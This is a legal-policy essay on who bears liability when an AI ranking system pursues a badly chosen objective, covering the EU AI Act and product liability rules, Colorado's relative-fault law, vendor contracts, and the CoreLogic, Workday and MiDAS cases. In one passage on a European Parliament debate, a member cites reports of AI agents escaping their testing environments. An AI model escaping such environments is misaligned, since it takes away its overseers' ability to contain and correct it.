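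Once the hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. A hospital whose managers had read the 2019 study would have had such a reason. Hospitals must also report serious incidents, which the Act defines as incidents or malfunctions that lead, even indirectly, to outcomes such as death or serious harm to health. Because the definition includes incidents as well as malfunctions, it can cover a specification error, in which nothing malfunctions. One hospital's report could thus lead to a correction for all the others. Private lawsuits do this slowly, or not at all if they end in a confidential settlement.

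The hospital must also tell patients when it uses a listed high-risk system to help make decisions about them. Patients would then learn that a ranking exists, which those in the American case usually did not know, but they would not necessarily learn what it predicts.

Article 27 also requires public bodies and private organisations that provide public services to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most of the listed high-risk systems. The assessment describes how they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to those people, the arrangements for human oversight, and what will happen if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The body or organisation then sends the results to the authorities on a standard questionnaire.

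A conscientious hospital could find the problem with the cost score while doing this, because describing the risks to sick patients would mean considering how a sick patient might rank low. But the article treats the intended purpose as given and requires the hospital to draw on the provider's information. It doesn't require the hospital to examine what the score predicts or whether another target would be better. A hospital may also rely on an existing assessment by the provider, in which case the people who chose the target will also have judged its effects. The duty doesn't apply to systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

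The 2026 amendments made it easier to check for racial bias. This check requires comparing scores across racial groups, but EU data protection law restricts the use of data on race. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use this data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The amendments extended this permission to deployers, because their actions can also cause bias. According to Osborne Clarke's text, the new permission does not oblige anyone to look for bias. A hospital can detect the underlying error without data on race by comparing scores with diagnoses.

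### A finished system, a commissioned system and a general tool

The Act gives its heaviest duties to the provider. In the hospital example, who counts as the provider depends on how the hospital obtained its ranking.

Suppose a vendor sells the hospital a finished ranking system under the vendor's name, making the vendor the provider and the hospital the deployer. If the vendor also chose cost as the target, the duties to test and document that choice rightly fall on the vendor. If the vendor offers several targets and the hospital picks cost, the vendor remains the provider, because its conformity assessment will have covered that option. The hospital has then chosen the objective without taking on any duty to justify it. But the vendor must test each option against the system's purpose, which gives it a reason to remove the bad ones.

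Under Article 25, the hospital becomes the provider if it makes a "substantial modification" to the system and the system remains high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not plan for it and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Retraining an illness model to predict cost would probably qualify, since the old test results would no longer show that the system did its job. A change of objective can therefore make the hospital the provider even when the purpose stays the same. A hospital that puts its own name on a vendor's high-risk product also becomes the provider, even if it chose nothing about how the product works, although a contract may allocate the duties differently.

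Now suppose the hospital commissions a ranking system from a software firm and puts it into service under its own name. The hospital is the provider as well as the deployer, because it had the system developed. The firm, as a supplier, must agree in writing to give the hospital the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply, but has no duty of its own to test the target. If the hospital wrote "predicted cost" into the contract, this result is sensible, because the organisation that chose the measure has to record, defend and test that choice.

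The result is much less sensible if the hospital asked for "the patients who need help most" and the firm chose cost as the target. The hospital is still the provider, although the firm made the decisive choice and understands the data better. A well-advised hospital would use the written agreement to make the firm disclose the target and the evidence for it, but a poorly advised one might sign a conformity declaration for a system whose objective it has never seen. The parties can also use branding to influence which of them is the provider, since the firm takes that role if the system goes into service under its name.

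Lastly, the hospital might buy a general-purpose tool and tell it to rank patients for the care programme. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider, and the tool's maker stops being the provider of that system. The legal role therefore closely follows the choice of purpose. Since the hospital also writes the instruction, the role usually follows the choice of objective too.

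If the maker sells its tool for any task, it is less clear whether the hospital has changed the tool's purpose. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* quotes Dessislava Savova, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance. She thinks a maker could argue that it did not design the system for the high-risk use, even if it did not prevent that use. The argument would fail if the maker's documents described such uses. A company that advertises its assistant to hospitals as a way to prioritise patients would therefore find it hard to avoid being the provider.

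The amended Article 25 expands the maker's duty to help the hospital. As the original provider, the maker must supply adequate technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and give targeted access for testing. Lawmakers also added fines for breaches. But the maker still owes none of this help if it has clearly stated, for example in its terms of use, that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The hospital can then have all of a provider's duties without the maker's help in meeting them.

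A provider must run a quality management system, assess conformity and keep technical documentation for ten years. It is hard to imagine a hospital doing this every time a nurse asks an assistant to list which discharged patients to call first. If the request falls within the high-risk category, the hospital may become a provider without anyone realising it. Many bad instructions fall outside the category. "Reduce readmissions", for example, is not a decision about who is eligible for care, so the duties might not apply until the agent began making such decisions.

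In these situations, who counts as the provider depends more on the system's purpose and whose name is on it than on who chose its objective. Lawmakers had a practical reason, since regulators can read a purpose in a brochure, while an objective may be one line of code. The drawback is that the party that chose the objective sometimes has no duty to check it.

### When the duties start

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, such as eligibility for public services, and a year later for products such as medical devices. Lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. According to the European Union's amending law, compliance had become more burdensome than expected because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies. The European Parliament's *Simplification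 of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the vote to 16 June. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the changes took effect on 27 July, six days before the first original deadline.

Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A ranking model sold to a private organisation in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules indefinitely, even if its use is on the high-risk list.

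This exception could discourage the correction that patients need. Replacing a cost label with an illness label is arguably a significant design change, so a firm that made it would have to meet every requirement of the Act, which it might have avoided by leaving the bad objective alone. Regulators could reduce the problem by interpreting "significant changes" narrowly when a provider is removing a risk, but the wording doesn't require them to.

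### Fines without compensation

A provider or deployer that breaches its main duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure is the limit. Osborne Clarke's text lists Article 26 but not Article 27 among the duties that carry these fines, so a hospital that skips its fundamental rights assessment faces only whatever penalty national law provides. Under the same text, each member state decides how far to fine its own public bodies. A public hospital that commissions a ranking system might therefore have all of a provider's duties but no risk of a fine.

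None of the money goes to patients. The Act gives an injured person no right to damages, and its definitions of provider and deployer don't determine who owes compensation. Lawmakers added the Act to the list of laws that consumer organisations can enforce through collective actions, so such an organisation might get a court to stop an unlawful use. Winning compensation would be harder, since the claimants would need a right to it under some other law, and patients of a public hospital may not count as consumers.

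A breach could still help a patient who sues under other rules. Breaking a mandatory safety rule can trigger the product liability directive's presumption of a defect. Suppose a firm sold a score for finding patients in need and tested it only on how well it predicted cost. A patient could argue that the firm broke the testing rule in Article 9, which exists partly to protect health. If the court agreed, the patient would no longer have to prove a defect, but would still have to show that the score led to the injury.

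National negligence law offers another route to compensation. In Germany, for example, a person who culpably breaks a law designed to protect others must compensate them for the resulting harm. Courts have not yet settled which of the AI Act's duties count as protective in this sense. If the deployer's duties do, a patient could sue a hospital that ignored warnings and kept using the score. This route could also cover some financial losses that the directive excludes.

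The documents the Act requires may prove more valuable than its penalties. Technical documentation that names the objective would show who chose cost and what they thought it represented. A fundamental rights assessment would show whether the hospital had considered sick patients with low spending. But providers and deployers generally have to keep the system's automatic logs for only six months, and a patient may take years to discover that they were passed over because of a ranking.

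The same papers can also help defendants. A firm that met every requirement would present its compliance as evidence of reasonable care. A court need not treat that evidence as conclusive, particularly if the firm's testing was thorough but measured the wrong thing.

### The abandoned liability directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based compensation claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's breach of duty had caused the system's output. The Commission dropped the proposal in 2025, a decision Stanciuc links to its campaign for simpler rules and a more competitive European economy.

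The directive would have helped some victims of specification errors, but less than its supporters suggest. Unlike the product liability rules, it could have covered discrimination and financial loss wherever national law allows such claims. But the patient would still have had to prove that the ranking caused the injury, because the directive presumed a causal link only between the breach and the output. For deployers of high-risk systems, the presumption depended on failures such as ignoring the instructions or feeding in irrelevant data, so it might not have applied to a hospital that chose a bad target from a menu and then followed the instructions.

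The withdrawal came up again on 22 October 2026, when the European Parliament debated global AI governance in Strasbourg. In *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, Soares (2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed national governments. Síkela said the Commission had supported the directive, but there was "a big reluctance by the Council" and no agreement in sight. He added that the AI Act and the revised product liability rules already cover certain aspects of liability.

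Socialist and Green members wanted the Commission to bring liability legislation back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes, and asked why AI companies should escape liability. According to Stanciuc, van Sparrentak wants a new liability act to also cover the testing and development of AI. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had said in an interview a few days earlier that fines can punish a violation without compensating anyone, and that victims still have trouble proving fault and causation, especially when systems make decisions autonomously.

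The centre-right opposed more regulation. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member who helped lead Parliament's work on the 2026 amendments, said that the Greens and Socialists were living on a "different planet" while European developers fell behind American and Chinese ones. She argued that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that at a summit in Dublin the week before, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had repeatedly described the Act as sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. Axel Voss, a German conservative, was an exception and called for international inspections, mandatory testing before AI systems reach the market, and liability requirements.

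Kokalari has a fair point that lawmakers can't yet know how well the rules work, because many haven't started to apply. But Benifei has the better argument on compensation. The AI Act was never meant to pay victims, and a patient harmed by a hospital's ranking next year won't be able to point to a breach of the high-risk duties before December. Van Sparrentak's analogy to an exploding charger fits specification errors less well than other failures, because the charger has malfunctioned. A closer comparison would be a charger that worked exactly as its maker described, but whose buyer had asked for the wrong voltage.

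Soares says that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member, answered Kokalari by pointing to reports of AI agents escaping their testing environments. A liability act written for that problem might do little about a hospital and a supplier whose software stays under control but ranks patients by the wrong measure.

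## The case for shared liability

A patient whom the hospital passed over usually can't tell who chose "predicted cost" as the objective. The evidence is in a purchase contract, some emails and perhaps a settings page, and the hospital and the software firm hold all of it. If only the party that chose the objective is liable, the patient has to guess which one that was before she sues, and she could lose the case if she guesses wrong. Shared liability lets her claim the whole loss from either party. The hospital and the firm can then use their own records to divide the damages between them.

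Shared liability would also reduce the incentive to draft a contract that hides who chose the objective. The contract's wording would still affect how much the hospital and the firm each pay, but the patient would receive full damages.

The same is true when one party goes bankrupt. A hospital can check a start-up's accounts before buying from it, or require it to carry insurance. A firm can turn down a customer that looks financially weak, but the patient has no say in either decision.

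Builders will object that a firm with a small share of the blame could end up paying all the damages. That is unfair to the firm, but if someone has to pay a bankrupt hospital's share, it is better for a party that helped cause the harm to pay than the person who suffered it. This argument is weaker for a firm that was 2% at fault than for one that was 30% at fault. Firms might also respond by refusing to sell to small clinics or by charging them more.

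Under shared liability, the patient must still show that the product was defective or that someone was careless. If the hospital and the firm were both careful about the target and the court finds no defect, her claim fails against both.

### A proposal for joint liability

In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) argued for joint liability while EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act. They thought liability for harmful outcomes would work better than much of the Act's detailed regulation. In their framework, who is liable depends on whether a system keeps changing after launch and whether problems with its data come from outside events or from people's strategic behaviour.

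Their example of a system that rarely changes is a licence plate reader at a car park. If the country redesigns its plates, the developer should be responsible for updating the reader. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the car park operator should bear the loss. A chatbot that keeps taking in new data is harder to deal with, because what people feed it can change its later answers. The developer would still be solely liable for outside causes, such as a shortage of text in some languages, but jointly liable with the deployer for manipulation.

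The paper ends with a broader proposal that the developer and the deployer of every system that keeps changing after launch share a duty to correct unlawful outcomes quickly. Kretschmer and colleagues reason that the company dealing with the public may lack the knowledge, technical capacity or power to fix a model, while the developer can't retrain it after every complaint, so a good fix may need both. They would therefore stop developers from using contracts to pass the duty to deployers or users, and would let a developer escape liability only if it had disclosed enough about the system's inputs.

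Their objection to such contracts applies well to objectives. If the firm that designed a ranking could make the hospital responsible for correcting it, the duty would fall on a party that may be unable to change the label. The rest of the proposal fits specification errors less well. The framework deals with missing, outdated or manipulated data, but the cost score's data recorded spending accurately. If unequal spending counts as an outside cause, the developer alone would be liable, even if the hospital had insisted on predicting cost. A duty to correct unlawful outcomes would also not cover a target that is unwise but legal. The disclosure condition is easier to adapt, since a firm could be required to tell the hospital exactly what the score predicts before escaping liability.

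### Several liable firms under the EU directive

EU product liability law already contains a version of shared liability. Under Article 12 of the directive, businesses liable for the same damage can be jointly and severally liable. In the earlier example, a medical records company built a specialist firm's risk model into its own product. If the model was defective, the patient could sue either firm or both. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If she can't identify any such business in the EU, she can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within a month becomes liable itself.

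But Article 12 covers only businesses liable under the directive. A hospital that bought a finished ranking system is a user, so the patient would have to sue it under national law, typically for negligence. If the hospital had the system designed for it, it counts as a manufacturer and could be jointly liable with the firm. The directive's version of shared liability therefore often leaves out the customer, the party most likely to have chosen a bad objective. It can also leave out a builder that has the component maker's defence.

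Article 13 partly makes up for the customer's absence by preventing a manufacturer from paying less because a third party's act or omission contributed to the damage. The example in the European Union directive's preamble is a hacker who exploits a security flaw, but the wording also covers a hospital that picked a bad target. A court can reduce the award if the injured person was careless, for example by failing to install a safety update, but a patient could hardly be careless about a ranking she had never heard of.

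A firm that has paid can then seek recourse under Article 14 from other businesses that are liable under the directive, and national law determines their shares. If a hospital is only a user, the directive preserves any rights of recourse under national law. Two firms that make the same mistake in different countries could therefore recover different amounts.

As an exception, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree by contract to waive its right of recourse against that company. The company must have been a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market. EU law defines this as having fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover or total assets of no more than €10 million, counting any linked companies. Lawmakers wanted to encourage innovation, and reasoned that the manufacturer of the whole product is liable to the victim anyway.

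Suppose the specialist, which has ten employees, chose cost as the target, and the records company has waived its right to recover damages from the specialist. If the patient sues the records company, that company pays all the damages for the specialist's mistake. The waiver does not protect the specialist if she sues it instead. The exception gives a small builder less reason to check its target, but it gives the larger company more reason to examine what it is buying.

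Article 15 prohibits any contract or national law that limits or excludes liability to the injured person, and the preamble rules out financial ceilings. A hospital could not use a consent form to make patients give up claims against its software supplier. If every liable business is bankrupt or no longer exists, member states may pay victims from compensation schemes, but the directive doesn't require them to.

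In May 2026, EU institutions corrected the directive so that it covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 instead of after 9 December. This closed a one-day gap between the old rules and the new ones.

### A claim for $1,000,000

The main alternative to joint and several liability is relative fault, under which each party pays only its own share. Suppose a court values a patient's injury at $1,000,000 and finds the hospital, which chose the objective, 70% at fault and the firm that built the ranking 30% at fault. The table shows what each party pays after any recourse, ignoring legal costs.

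| Rule and circumstances | Patient receives | Hospital pays | Firm pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several, both solvent | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| Relative fault, both solvent | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| Joint and several, hospital bankrupt | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Relative fault, hospital bankrupt | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 |

As long as both parties can pay, the rules differ only in who has to collect each party's share. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect $1,000,000 from the firm, which then has to recover $700,000 from the hospital. Under relative fault, she has to win against both to collect the full amount. If she sues only the firm, she gets at most $300,000, and in many American states the firm can ask the jury to assign fault to a hospital that isn't in the lawsuit.

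If the hospital is bankrupt and pays nothing, the firm bears the hospital's $700,000 share under joint and several liability, and the patient bears it under relative fault. A bankrupt hospital may still pay its creditors something. If it paid ten cents on the dollar, the firm would recover $70,000 and bear $930,000 under joint and several liability, while the patient would receive a total of $370,000 under relative fault.

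A start-up is often more likely to fail than a public hospital. If the firm went bankrupt instead, the hospital would pay $1,000,000 under joint and several liability. Under relative fault, the hospital would pay $700,000 and the patient would lose the remaining $300,000.

The exact percentages also matter more to the patient under relative fault. Each ten percentage points of blame that the court shifts from a solvent firm to a bankrupt hospital costs her $100,000. The firm has an incentive to argue for that shift, and the hospital may have no one to contest it.

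Some states combine the two rules. Texas, for example, generally makes a defendant jointly and severally liable only if it was more than 50% at fault. A firm that was 30% at fault would owe $300,000 even if the hospital could pay nothing. The threshold protects minor contributors, but it leaves the patient with the same $700,000 shortfall as pure relative fault.

### Colorado's rule of relative fault

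Colorado has adopted relative fault for claims that an AI-assisted decision was discriminatory. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May, replaces a 2024 law that the state never implemented and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law drops the earlier duties of care and impact assessments. It relies mainly on documentation for deployers and notices to the people affected, in areas such as jobs, loans, insurance and healthcare.

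In lawsuits under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws, Section 6-1-1707 requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers "based on their relative fault for the violation". The section creates no joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits. It doesn't list factors for setting the percentages, so a jury gets no guidance from it on whether choosing a bad target is worse than building a model for that target without asking questions.

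Colorado's section 6-1-1707 covers only discrimination, which doesn't by itself trigger liability under the EU directive. A Black patient ranked below a healthier White patient might benefit from the Colorado rule even without an injury, but only if existing state law treated the ranking as unlawful discrimination. The firm would reply that its software never used race. A patient who had a stroke and sued for negligence would have to rely on Colorado's general injury law, which already limits most defendants' liability to their own share.

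The rule is awkward to apply to hospitals. Except in employment matters, sections 6-1-1701 to 6-1-1706 don't apply to healthcare providers subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, or to contractors that handle patient data for them. The exemption doesn't mention section 6-1-1707, so the rule on dividing fault apparently still applies to hospitals. But the exempted sections include the one that defines "developer" and "deployer", so a court would have to decide what those words mean in a hospital case. They also include the developer's duty to document its system, so a firm could bear a share of the fault for a hospital's ranking even though the law never required it to disclose the ranking's limitations.

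### Who "configured" the system when the client chose the objective

A developer is liable under section 6-1-1707 only to the extent that the deployer used the developer's system in a manner "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for by the developer", and only if the system materially influenced the decision. Any one of the listed terms is enough to meet the first condition.

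If the hospital wrote "predicted cost" into the contract, the firm contracted for that use. If the hospital asked for "the patients who need help most" and the firm chose cost, the firm configured the system that way. If the hospital picked cost from a menu, the firm could argue that the hospital configured the system, but the firm had still documented the option. In all three cases the firm remains potentially liable, and the hospital's role affects only the percentage of fault assigned to each party. This is sensible because a jury can give most of the blame to whoever insisted on the target without fully excusing the other party.

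The wording is less clear for a general-purpose agent. Suppose a firm markets an agent to hospitals for prioritising patients, and a manager tells it to rank the most expensive patients first. The firm may be liable if "manner" refers to the kind of decision, since it marketed the agent for that purpose. If "manner" refers to the particular target, the hospital alone bears any liability, because the firm never intended or documented that target.

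The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), filed on 11 August, give some support to the broader meaning. Developers must describe the types of decisions they intend a system for, but they don't have to list acceptable targets. The draft doesn't define "configured", but one rule refers to a deployer that "further configures" a system, so the department evidently expects customers to do some of the configuring. The same rule requires a company that builds someone else's system into its own product to make reasonable efforts to get the original developer's documentation and pass it on. This could help an employer find out what its hiring software predicts, if the original developer wrote that down.

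If a court decides that a use falls outside the developer's limits, the developer owes nothing under the section. Suppose the developer would otherwise have been 30% at fault and owed $300,000. The law doesn't specify whether the hospital would pay that amount or the patient would go without it.

### The lawsuit and the attorney general's rules

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to block Colorado's earlier law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, xAI and the attorney general jointly asked a federal court to suspend enforcement. The court barred the attorney general from acting on violations that occur no later than 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order also covers violations of any replacement law passed in the same session. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still suspended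 on 8 October. The start date had not moved by 20 November, when Zweifel-Keegan gave 1 January as the deadline for companies to comply.

The court order restrains only the attorney general, so it shouldn't prevent a person from suing over discrimination under existing state law. Once the new law takes effect, a court hearing that claim would have to divide the fault.

The attorney general must adopt rules before 1 January. His department issued a revised draft on 6 October and scheduled a public hearing for 26 October. The department kept the start date but said it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement doesn't bind the department later. The Chamber wants the duties in the rules to start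 at least twelve months after the final version appears.

Businesses also want to know how to divide responsibilities when a deployer relies on an outside vendor's tool, a question the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) raises. The attorney general may clarify some of this, but the legislature required him to write rules only about notices and consumers' rights. Courts will probably have to decide how to set the percentages.

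### How contracts move the loss

A contract between the hospital and the firm doesn't bind the patient, but it can change whether the hospital or the firm finally pays. Suppose both are solvent and face the same $1,000,000 claim under joint and several liability. If the hospital has promised to indemnify the firm for any claim arising from the ranking, the firm can pass on its $300,000 share, and the hospital pays the full $1,000,000. If the hospital is bankrupt, the indemnity is worth little and the firm still has to pay the full amount.

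A liability cap can also favour the firm, making its final bill depend on whom the patient sues. Suppose the contract limits what the firm owes the hospital to one year's licence fee of $100,000, and the cap covers recourse claims. If the patient sues the hospital, it pays her $1,000,000 and can recover only $100,000 from the firm, so the hospital bears $900,000 and the firm bears $100,000. If she sues the firm instead, the firm pays her in full, recovers the hospital's $700,000 share and bears $300,000.

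Vendors can also use acceptable-use terms to prohibit certain uses of a product. If the terms forbid using an agent to rank patients for care and a hospital does it anyway, the firm can claim breach of contract. In a Colorado discrimination case, the ban would also help the firm show that it had not contracted for that use. It would help much less if the firm's salespeople had promoted the agent for ranking patients, because marketing a use is enough to bring the developer under the law. Colorado's law also exempts some consumer chatbots if an acceptable-use policy prohibits using them for important decisions about people and nobody markets or configures them for that purpose. Under the EU directive, a ban gives the firm less protection against a patient's claim if the misuse was foreseeable.

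A contract can sometimes assign the loss fairly. If the firm recommended predicting illness and the hospital insisted on predicting cost, an indemnity from the hospital makes it pay for its own choice. But if the same clause is in the firm's standard terms, the hospital also pays when the firm chose cost and never mentioned it. The outcome then reflects bargaining power, which small clinics rarely have.

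Some evidence suggests that software companies use contracts this way. The cap that CrowdStrike invoked against Delta is one example. According to the preamble to the European Union directive, businesses in some member states already used contracts to waive recourse against small software makers. Davis Wright Tremaine advises deployers in Colorado to review the indemnities and other risk-sharing terms in their vendor contracts. These examples don't establish how common such terms are among AI vendors, and hospitals seldom publish their contracts.

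Colorado's legislature restricted indemnities in discrimination cases. Under section 6-1-1707, a contract term is void if it shields a developer or deployer from damages for its own acts or omissions. A firm found 30% at fault could not make the hospital pay its $300,000 share. This comes close to the ban that Kretschmer and colleagues wanted, but it also stops the hospital from passing its share to the firm. A developer can still enforce an indemnity if it met its documentation duties and the deployer used the system in a way the developer had not intended, marketed or contracted for. The law does not restrict most other commercial terms. A court might have to decide whether a very low cap has the effect of an indemnity. That question matters less under relative fault, because a party that pays only its own share has nothing to recover from the other.

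Both parties can still insure against their shares of the liability. As with a firm's own prices, premiums would discourage badly chosen targets only if the insurer asked what the software predicts.

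## Who could have spotted the bad objective: court cases and investigations

Whether the objective-setter or the builder should pay depends partly on whether the objective-setter understood its own aim better than anyone else did, and whether the builder could see the same mistake recurring across its customers. Lawsuits sometimes bring out contracts, emails and testimony that can help answer these questions. In four disputes, over tenant screening, job applications, unemployment benefits and an aircraft's flight controls, one organisation set at least part of the aim and another built the system. Only the job-screening software appears to learn from data. The other three systems mostly followed fixed rules, so these disputes are better evidence of who knew that a rule was bad than of how a strong optimizer behaves.

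### CoreLogic: the landlord chose the filter

In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger apartment in her Connecticut building so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a traumatic brain injury the year before, could live with her. The property manager, WinnResidential, screened him with CrimSAFE, a product from CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. The result was "Record(s) Found", and WinnResidential turned him down. The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which Arroyo later got dismissed.

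The Second Circuit's opinion in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026) describes the choices made by CoreLogic and by the landlord, WinnResidential. CoreLogic collected records from more than 800 jurisdictions, sorted them into categories and built the filter. WinnResidential picked the types of offence that counted, decided whether a charge without a conviction was enough, and set how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. It also chose to hide the full reports from its on-site staff because it worried that leasing commissions would influence them. Staff received a default message with instructions to verify that the records applied to the applicant and then follow their own screening policies. The leasing agent, who couldn't see the record, told Arroyo only that her son's application had failed.

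WinnResidential's managers could have looked at the report and seen a single unproven charge. Yet when Arroyo complained to the state's human rights commission, the company denied knowing "the exact details as to the denial of each applicant", because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. CoreLogic had less reason to look at any one applicant, but it could more easily see how its categories worked across many landlords. Cohen Milstein, the plaintiffs' law firm, argues in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center, et al. v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* that the product could disproportionately affect racial minorities and that CoreLogic took no steps to modify it.

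WinnResidential let Mikhail move in ten days after the commission held a hearing, and it settled with his mother. She and a local housing charity then sued CoreLogic in 2018, arguing that rejecting people over criminal records harmed Black and Hispanic applicants more. In *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023), the District of Connecticut ruled for CoreLogic on this claim, holding that the federal Fair Housing Act did not cover a company that made no rental decisions. The Justice Department objected in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*. According to Law360 (2023), the government accepted that CoreLogic's lack of control over the landlord's final decision was relevant, but it asked the appeals court to send the case back to the trial court to reconsider CoreLogic's liability.

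On 20 February 2026 the Second Circuit agreed with the government that the Act exempts no class of defendant, but ruled for CoreLogic. Under the Act, a defendant is liable only for harm at the "first step" after its conduct, and here the landlord's own decisions came between CoreLogic's conduct and the harm. Arroyo had argued that CoreLogic could have prevented the harm by leaving out old records and charges that never led to a conviction. The judges replied that federal law allows companies to report charges less than seven years old, and that foreseeable harm is not enough to make a company liable. They also reversed a small award to Arroyo over her requests for her son's file, which left her with nothing from CoreLogic.

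So the court did not need to decide what CoreLogic knew about the effects of its product. It also didn't decide whether WinnResidential's criteria were unlawful, because WinnResidential had settled. The ruling protects vendors whose customers actually control the settings. It would give less protection to a firm that sold a hospital a "risk engine" without explaining that the engine predicted cost, because the judges relied heavily on how much the landlord controlled and how clearly CoreLogic had explained that control.

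### Workday: a vendor as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications, and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability. Four more plaintiffs over 40 joined him, according to the Northern District of California's 2025 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

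It is hard to tell who set the objective. Employers decide what jobs they are filling, and some could switch Workday's AI features on or off, according to Midpage's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday built the features that score and sort applicants. The plaintiffs allege that those features operate with the employers' biases and flawed training data. If so, Workday's software may have learned the harmful part of the objective from employers' past choices, without anyone writing it down. But this remains an allegation, and the published rulings don't establish what the software optimizes for.

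Workday first argued that anti-discrimination law covers employers and that it wasn't one. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she rejected the theory that Workday was an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she accepted that it could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates. She wrote that, on the facts Mobley alleged, the software was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth".

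CoreLogic won on a similar distinction. CrimSAFE applied criteria that a landlord had picked from a list, and the landlord's staff could read the record behind each result. A hospital's cost score is more like Workday's product, because the software does the ranking and the score doesn't show the reasons for it.

The later rulings have been procedural. On 16 May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action over alleged age discrimination. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) describes the collective as "believed to include millions of job applicants", and Workday had speculated that the number might be in the hundreds of millions. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice", as People of Color in Tech reports. That July she extended the collective to applicants whom employers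 had screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. People who had applied since September 2020 at age 40 or older had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*.

HR Dive reports that in January 2026 Workday tried another argument, citing two federal appeals courts for the view that the age discrimination statute does not let job applicants sue over a practice merely because it has an unequal effect. The court issued an order on 6 March, and the age claim survived. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, summed up the order as "not much, carry on". At the end of April, Akin Gump still described the discrimination claims as going ahead. Workday can contest the collective after the two sides exchange evidence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward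 as Age Claim Class Action*.

No court has found that Workday's software discriminates, and the company says that the 2025 ruling "relies on allegations, not evidence". But if older applicants do badly at thousands of employers, Workday is the only party that could see the whole pattern, because each employer sees only its own applicants. An employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done in the job, and Workday doesn't learn that either. What Workday knew may hardly matter legally, because a claim based on unequal effects doesn't require proof that the defendant intended or even noticed them.

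### MiDAS: a rule that treated silence as fraud

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a $47 million system called MiDAS in October 2013 to administer benefits and look for fraud. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, a 2023 Sixth Circuit decision, a judge describes one of the system's rules, "income spreading". Suppose a woman collects benefits in January, finds a job and earns $1,300 in March. MiDAS divided the $1,300 by the 13 weeks of the quarter and credited her with earning $100 each week, including the weeks in January when she had no job. It then sent her a questionnaire. If she didn't return it, the system issued a finding of fraud.

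The MiDAS case is mostly a specification error. Sharon Moffett-Massey, who ran the agency from April 2014, testified that apart from occasional problems "it did what we thought it was to do". Some cases look more like malfunctions. According to Government Technology, a man named Kester had accurately reported quitting his job, and MiDAS could not have found him guilty of fraud if it had had access to his report. Wanda Stokes, who was later in charge of the clean-up, refused to say whether the system was faulty or the state had used it improperly.

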